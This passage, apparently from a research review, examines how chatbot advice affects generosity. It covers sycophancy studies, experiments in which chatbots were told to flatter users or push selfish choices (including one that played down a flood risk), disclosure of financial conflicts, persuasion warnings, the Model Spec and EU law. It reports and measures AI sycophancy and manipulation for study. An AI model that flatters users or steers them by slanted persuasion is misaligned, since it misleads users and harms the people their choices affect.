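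A chatbot might affect people's generosity without giving any advice about it. In *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality*, Pisch, Undorf and colleagues (2025) had 158 participants work on a language task with either a person or an AI assistant, then play dictator games. Those who had worked with the assistant were less prosocial, but only if they were women. Because the effect appeared in only one subgroup of a small sample, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

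### Approval after a quarrel

Maier and colleagues' chatbot showed *sycophancy*, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter the user. The best-known evidence that sycophancy makes people less considerate comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

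The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one exchange from the study. Someone asked whether it had been wrong to leave a bag of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The 51% figure is less damning than it sounds. The human figure is 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts, and any second group of readers would have sided with some of the posters. Maier and colleagues also object that Reddit users may be unusually argumentative. But Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other human judges, and Maier and colleagues still found a large gap between chatbots and ordinary people chatting under the same conditions.

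Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how this approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a single reply. The approving replies were GPT-4o's original responses to the posts. For the disapproving ones, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite its reply to follow the arguments of the human who had blamed the poster, while keeping its own style, according to a preprint of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A difference in tone is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

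In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The approving version endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do, so it fairly represents an ordinary assistant.

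Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Willingness to repair, approving versus disapproving AI | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |
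| Belief in being right, approving versus disapproving AI | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |

The effect was much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about what had happened. The results also measure intentions, since nobody had to apologise. The closest measure of behaviour comes from messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After disapproving replies, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after approving ones.

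One reason may be that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Someone who isn't thinking about the person they hurt may underestimate how much an apology would mean, which in Bénabou and colleagues' theory would make them less likely to offer one. A chatbot could have this effect just by talking only about the user, without arguing that selfishness is acceptable.

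But in these experiments, the replies that approved of the user's conduct also didn't mention the other person, so either the approval or the omission could be responsible. The disapproving replies to the imagined conflicts used arguments from people who were explaining what the author had done wrong, which is hard to do without mentioning whom the author wronged. Researchers could separate the two by writing replies that approve of the user's conduct but describe how it looked to the other person.

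A bigger problem is that every group received advice. The approving replies may have caused all of the difference between the groups, or none of it if the disapproving replies made people more prosocial. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that readers often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. A group that read no reply would have avoided that difficulty.

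### Compared with no advice at all

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included people who received no advice. Each of their roughly 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 decisions, most of them for real money. The decisions ranged from choosing investments and estimating taxes to playing the dictator game and the public goods game. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount" in the dictator game. For each decision, they then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning, or went straight to their final choice.

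The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration that favoured that leaning than one that didn't. Yet people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% of them expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

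The likely explanation is that even slanted advice contains information. Participants who talked to the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer, and their choices converged more when it stated more facts. Users may also discount a chatbot's flattery. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than those who used it less, which would make sense if experience had taught them not to take a chatbot's approval too seriously. This fits Bénabou and colleagues' point that one-sided advice can't consistently mislead listeners who allow for the adviser's bias.

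Two conversations about the public goods game illustrate the difference. A player leaning towards a small contribution asked the ordinary chatbot what it would do. It said that contributing nothing would earn the player the most, but that it would probably give "something moderate rather than zero". The player contributed $1.61 out of $3. Another player with the same leaning talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, which praised their instincts and called it "perfectly fine" to put their own finances first. That player contributed nothing. Conlon and Schwardmann chose these conversations as examples, so they show how the chatbots talked but not what usually happened.

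The 0.22 figure covers all 30 decisions, most of which have nothing to do with altruism. Conlon and Schwardmann classed eight as moral, including the dictator game, the public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how each chatbot changed people's choices compared with no conversation, in standard deviations. In the moral decisions, "more" usually means the more generous option. One exception is a decision about a policy that raises both incomes and inflation.

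| | People leaning towards more | People leaning towards less |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot, moral decisions | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| Ordinary chatbot, other decisions | −0.11 | +0.05 |
| More sycophantic chatbot, moral decisions | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| More sycophantic chatbot, other decisions | −0.02 | +0.01 |

The standard errors for the moral decisions are about 0.05, so most of those figures could be due to chance. The convergence in moral decisions was not statistically significant either, although it didn't differ detectably from the convergence elsewhere. But neither chatbot seems to have made people who leaned towards less choose even less, and if anything, they chose slightly more.

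Of the figures for moral decisions, only the 0.14 is unlikely to be due to chance. When the more sycophantic chatbot encouraged people who already leaned towards being more generous, they went further in that direction. It also encouraged people who leaned towards being less generous, as it was told to, but there was no sign that they went further. Taken at face value, the encouragement had more effect towards generosity than away from it.

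The difference between the two groups is weak evidence, since it is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.07. People who intend to send little or nothing also have hardly any room to send less, so flattery could not have lowered their choices much. And because their choices start near the bottom of the scale, a chatbot that only made them less consistent would raise their average. Conlon and Schwardmann found some sign of this in the decisions with only two options.

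### When agreement becomes a selfish push

An assistant that only agrees with its users could still make people more selfish overall if most of them already lean that way. Suppose agreement moves each person's donation £5 further in the direction they already favour. If half of users lean towards keeping more of their money and half towards giving more, the effects cancel. If 70% lean towards keeping more, they each give £5 less while the other 30% give £5 more, so the average donation falls by £2 even though the chatbot moves people equally far in both directions.

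People who ask for moral advice may well lean towards self-interest more than others do. An employee who wants to keep the $300 but feels uneasy has a reason to ask, while one who is sure that they should return it does not. Rabin's theory predicts that the uneasy employee will look for a justification for keeping it. None of the experiments measured which way people who bring moral questions to a chatbot are leaning.

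The argument's weak point is its assumption that agreement moves people further in the direction they favour. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did not have that effect. If 70% of a group lean towards less, their results for moral decisions imply a rise of about 0.08 standard deviations. Chance could explain that rise, but it is no evidence of a fall. Maier and colleagues' results are more concerning, since donations were lowest after AI advice, but they don't establish a fall either.

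Cheng and colleagues' results seem to be the exception, and the missing control group may fully explain why. The kind of decision may also matter. Their participants were judging something they had already done, often to someone they knew, and admitting fault would have been unpleasant. Dividing a few dollars with a stranger is less threatening to people's self-image, and it leaves a chatbot plenty of facts to contribute. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy could do more harm in decisions that involve people's identity.

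A chatbot's effect also depends on what it replaces. Someone who would otherwise have asked a blunt friend loses the friend's disapproval, and for that person Cheng and colleagues made the right comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann's control group better represents someone who would have asked nobody. Someone who would have asked a polite stranger might not notice much difference, because the human advisers in the donation experiment rarely challenged anyone.

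People could make matters worse by seeking out the chatbots that flatter them most. Cheng and colleagues' participants were 13% more inclined to return to the approving AI than to the disapproving one, and rated its replies as better. But there seems to be a limit to how much agreement most people want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were marginally less willing to use it again. They were also less keen to consult a chatbot about moral decisions than about other decisions.

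Chatbots also don't appear to be getting more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models, including the leading ones of September 2026. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but sycophancy has shown no upward trend since 2024, and about three-quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment.

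### How often people ask, and whether they follow the advice

Many people ask chatbots about their personal lives. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a person, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. Among Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, 834 out of 1,510 used AI for advice on personal decisions, though people who take online surveys may use it more than most. These figures cover personal advice in general and don't measure how often people ask whether to do right by someone else against their own interests.

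Most people also report following a chatbot's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported that they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked participants two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was still 60% for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations. Following the advice did not improve people's well-being.

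The 75% is a doubtful measure of influence, because a sycophantic chatbot may approve of a plan the person would have carried out anyway. If 87 out of 100 users hear that their plan is a good one, as in the donation experiment, and 80% of those 87 would have gone through with it regardless, about 70 people could truthfully report following advice that didn't change what they did.

To find out how much effect the advice had, researchers would have to record what people planned to do before the conversation and compare those people with others who made plans but had no conversation. If they recruited people facing a choice between their own interests and someone else's, they could also see which way each person was leaning when they asked for advice, and whether the chatbot made them more or less likely to follow that leaning.

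## What this means for AI advice on ethical choices

If AI systems move people further towards self-interest than towards altruism, equal numbers of selfish and prosocial pushes would still make people more selfish on average. Suppose half of the chatbots that people consult push one way and half push the other. The average change in behaviour, or drift, is then

drift = ½ × prosocial effect − ½ × selfish effect

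In the flood game that Møller and colleagues ran, non-personalised prosocial chatbots raised contributions by 0.32 tokens, and selfish ones lowered them by 0.68. With an equal mix of the two, the drift is 0.16 − 0.34, or −0.18 tokens per player in each round, a fall of 3% from the control group's average. Personalised chatbots raised contributions by 0.27 tokens or lowered them by 0.89, so the drift is −0.31, a fall of 5%. Average bonuses would fall by more, about 7% without personalisation and 12% with it. To keep contributions steady, prosocial pushes would have to outnumber selfish ones by about two to one without personalisation and more than three to one with it.

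The drift is half the asymmetry, so it disappears if the two effects are equal. Reasons to doubt the asymmetry, such as the selfish chatbots' larger requests, are also reasons to doubt the drift. If talking to any chatbot lowered contributions, the drift would appear even with equally persuasive selfish and prosocial arguments. The calculation assumes that half the groups get one chatbot and half get the other. Møller and colleagues did not test groups whose members heard different advice, as they would in everyday life.

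Even the direction of the drift is uncertain, because the same calculation with Hillenbrand and Verrina's online stories gives a drift of 0.3 points out of ten towards generosity.

### Four ways to advise

Ordinary chatbots don't divide their advice evenly between selfishness and altruism, so any drift also depends on how developers design them. When the employee asks about the extra $300, a chatbot could support the employee's leaning, present both sides, favour the prosocial option, or give the relevant facts without a recommendation. An invented second case shows why choosing between these is difficult. A woman has already spent most of her savings on her brother's debts and is inclined to lend him the rest.

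| Policy | Employee who wants to keep the $300 | Sister inclined to lend her last savings |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the user's leaning | Supports keeping it | Supports lending |
| Present both sides | Argues for keeping it and for returning it | Argues for lending and for refusing |
| Favour the prosocial option | Urges returning it | Urges lending |
| Decline to recommend | Explains how payroll corrections work | Explains what she could lose |

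The best argument for following the user's leaning is autonomy, since users know their own circumstances and have to live with their decisions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a related argument about which instructions its models should obey. It says that training them to decide by the company's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same worry applies to advice, because one company's view of how generous people should be could influence all its users.

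But the user isn't always the only person affected. A payroll clerk who has to cover the missing $300 isn't part of the conversation with the chatbot. The user may also be unsure what to do, and if the chatbot simply agrees with them, they don't get the considerations they were asking for.

Presenting both sides would give the sister a reason to refuse, which she might not have thought of herself. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* defends the principle behind this policy, saying that models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda.

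However, giving two arguments equal space does not give them equal influence. If one chatbot in the flood game had made both arguments and their effects had added up, contributions would have fallen by 0.36 tokens without personalisation and 0.62 with it. That is twice the drift, because every player would have heard both arguments instead of one. The effects might not add up, since people who see two arguments together can compare them. But someone looking for an excuse, as in Rabin's theory, needs only one good argument for keeping the money, and a balanced answer includes one.

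AI advice that favours the prosocial option could offset a drift towards selfishness and protect people outside the conversation. Møller and colleagues defend the general aim, writing that encouraging cooperation on a large scale is "increasingly necessary" for problems such as climate change. Their cooperative chatbots also left players slightly richer.

If this policy applied to everyone, the chatbot would urge the sister to give more when she already gives too much. Steering people towards generosity without telling them is also paternalistic, even when the advice is sound. And if a few companies supply most chatbots, a slight bias in each conversation could change many people's moral habits. OpenAI rejects this role for its models in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, describing benefit to humanity as the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

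Under a narrower policy, an AI would favour meeting clear obligations, such as returning money that belongs to someone else, without urging sacrifices that people don't owe anyone. That would help in both the employee's case and the sister's, although a company would still have to decide which obligations are clear.

The last option, declining to recommend, makes it harder for users to shift responsibility to the chatbot. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra found that selfish advice serves as a partial excuse, which an employee who received no recommendation would not have. Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's recommendations influenced people about as much without reasons as with them, so leaving out the recommendation could remove much of a chatbot's influence.

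But declining to give a verdict is not neutral if doing nothing means keeping the money. It could also fail the sister, who may need to hear plainly that she has done enough. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, an earlier version of OpenAI's rules called refusing to discuss a topic "itself a form of agenda". That objection applies less to a chatbot that discusses the facts and withholds only its verdict.

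### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's current rules combine parts of several of these policies. In October 2026, the company reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the new version's five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. In the overpayment case, human agency would mean leaving the decision to the employee, and care would be a reason to mention the payroll clerk.

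*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's passage most relevant to moral advice. The passage warns against optimising for a user's immediate approval, but also against privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which risks "paternalism or worse". Under the Spec, GPT can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, or that a harder choice might better serve the user's deeper commitments. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

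Under this approach, a chatbot could ask the employee how they would feel in a year about having kept the money, but should not pressure them to return it. Both of OpenAI's examples favour restraint over impulse, which might make the advice somewhat prosocial in practice. Still, the passage does not require the model to put other people's interests ahead of the user's, and the sister's deeper commitments could support either choice.

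The Spec also tells GPT to approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask it to take a particular perspective, as can developers who build products on it, but it should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. So GPT shouldn't follow the employee's leaning without being asked, but an employee who asks for the best case for keeping the money could presumably get it.

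One of the "red lines" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a pledge against manipulating people and undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the red lines are unchanged in the new version. The pledge would most clearly apply to a large campaign of deception. It is much less clear whether an honest but one-sided argument for keeping $300 counts as manipulation.

Published rules are also an uncertain guide to what models do. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The sister's loan is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do little to show a model how to handle difficult ones.

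Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models is a constitution, which, as Mowshowitz notes, emphasises character and virtue more than rules of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and to appeal to their self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. A model that followed this would not play down the danger the way the selfish chatbot did in the flood game. It could still truthfully tell the employee that the company is unlikely to notice.

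### What EU law prohibits

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI only under demanding conditions. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The system must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. That choice must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

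The test applies equally to selfish and prosocial pushes. Harm to other people counts, so a selfish push is not exempt just because the user gains from it. But a chatbot that gives the employee only true reasons for keeping the $300 deceives nobody, and the loss to a large company would hardly be significant.

The selfish chatbot in the flood game comes closer, because its instructions were to play down the risk. Players lost less than 20 cents each on average, which is not significant harm either. But a similar chatbot that deceived residents of a real town into not paying for flood defences might well fall under the ban. A prosocial chatbot that deceived the sister into giving away her last savings might too.

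The Act also requires providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) point out in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* that this disclosure does not tell users whose interests the AI serves. In the dice experiment, learning that an AI had written the advice also made no detectable difference.

EU financial law goes further and requires investment advisers to act in the client's best interests, including when they use a chatbot. That standard would be a poor model for moral advice, because a duty based only on the employee's finances would favour the selfish option of keeping the $300. Greubel and colleagues also suggest blocking recommendations for any product that never pays more than an equivalent one and sometimes pays less, unless something about the client justifies it. That kind of rule can't be used to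 choose between keeping and returning the $300, because returning it makes one person worse off and another better off.

### Telling people whose interests the AI serves

Greubel and colleagues tested whether people resist a chatbot's advice more when they know that its provider may have a financial interest in their choice. Investors in their experiment chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index but charged different fees. The amount someone invested determined which fund paid more, however the index moved. For example, someone who invested 100 units a period would have 89.2 left after fees in one fund and 91.2 in the other, before any growth.

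Most investors first talked to an adviser, which the researchers had randomly assigned to promote either the better or the worse fund. Some talked to a chatbot described in the instructions only as an AI adviser. Others talked to the same chatbot but learned that their bank provided it and that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on the investor's choice. The table shows the percentage who chose the better fund. Among investors who received no advice, 63.7% chose it.

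| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |

When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, disclosing the bank's interest protected investors by less than a percentage point. The 95% range runs from 7 points of added harm to about 9 points of protection, so disclosure could have prevented as much as 30% of the damage. The researchers also ran the two chatbot conditions on different days, which makes a small difference harder to rule out.

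The disclosure did not identify which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so investors knew the advice might be biased but not in which direction. A clearer warning might have worked better, but Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2026) in which explicitly labelling products as sponsored did not significantly reduce a persuasive chatbot's influence either.

This experiment also shows that a drift can appear without any conflict between selfishness and altruism. If the ordinary chatbot promoted each fund half the time, 60.8% of investors would choose the better one, compared with 63.7% of those who received no advice. Chance could explain a fall that small. But most people chose the better fund without advice, so bad advice could change more decisions than good advice could.

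Disclosure might work even less well for moral choices. The investors wanted the better fund and had good reason to be wary of a biased adviser, but an employee who wants to keep the $300 may not care why the chatbot approves. Often there is no outside interest to disclose, because the employee profits. Disclosure has a more obvious use when a business gains from its customers' dishonesty, as in the dice experiment, where advisers earned more when readers reported higher rolls. A customer who learned of that interest might become suspicious, but might also feel that the business had given them permission to lie.

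Greubel and colleagues suggest using customer satisfaction to spot bad advice, but this also works poorly for ethical choices. Investors in their study rated the ordinary chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one, so low ratings could help reveal harmful advice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, however, people preferred the chatbot that told them they were right. A company that relied on ratings to check moral advice might end up rewarding chatbots for excusing users' behavior.

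In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg argues that the objective built into the AI and the economic interests behind it are what matter, and calls for monitoring and audits. Auditors could test moral advice by giving a chatbot matched cases from users with opposite leanings and checking what it recommends. They would still need one of the four policies as a standard for judging those recommendations.

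### Warning people about persuasion

General warnings about AI persuasion have produced better results. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short warning that developers or users can prompt AI models to persuade people, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% range 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. It did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI.

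In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this made no detectable difference. Knowing that an AI might be trying to persuade them seems to have been enough.

Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently outside politics, and leave prosocial persuasion to future research. Their first experiment included a donation, but participants only chose which of two organisations should receive it, so following the chatbot's advice cost them nothing.

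A more important difference for selfish pushes is that Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against the participant's initial view unless that view was near the middle of the scale. A warning therefore gave most people a reason to dismiss arguments they already disagreed with. People may want to believe an argument for keeping $300, so they might ignore a warning about it.

If so, warnings could make the drift worse. The table shows how this could happen in the flood game, assuming that a warning halves an effect whenever people heed it.

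| Pushes that the warning weakens | Drift, not personalised | Drift, personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (no warning) | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| Both | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| Only prosocial | −0.26 | −0.38 |
| Only selfish | −0.01 | −0.09 |

A warning that weakened only AI advice to act altruistically would increase the drift toward self-interest, even though it made people harder to persuade overall. A warning could also reduce the drift, since people may be especially suspicious of a chatbot that encourages them to be selfish.

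The closest evidence comes from Aharon and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where both kinds of advice still influenced players who knew which choice the chatbot would promote. But those players may have followed the advice because they expected the other person to follow it too. An employee deciding alone whether to report an overpayment has no such reason to follow advice they know is biased. Researchers could test whether a warning would protect that employee by running a giving experiment with both selfish and prosocial pushes, adding a warning to half the conversations, and comparing how much it weakens each push.
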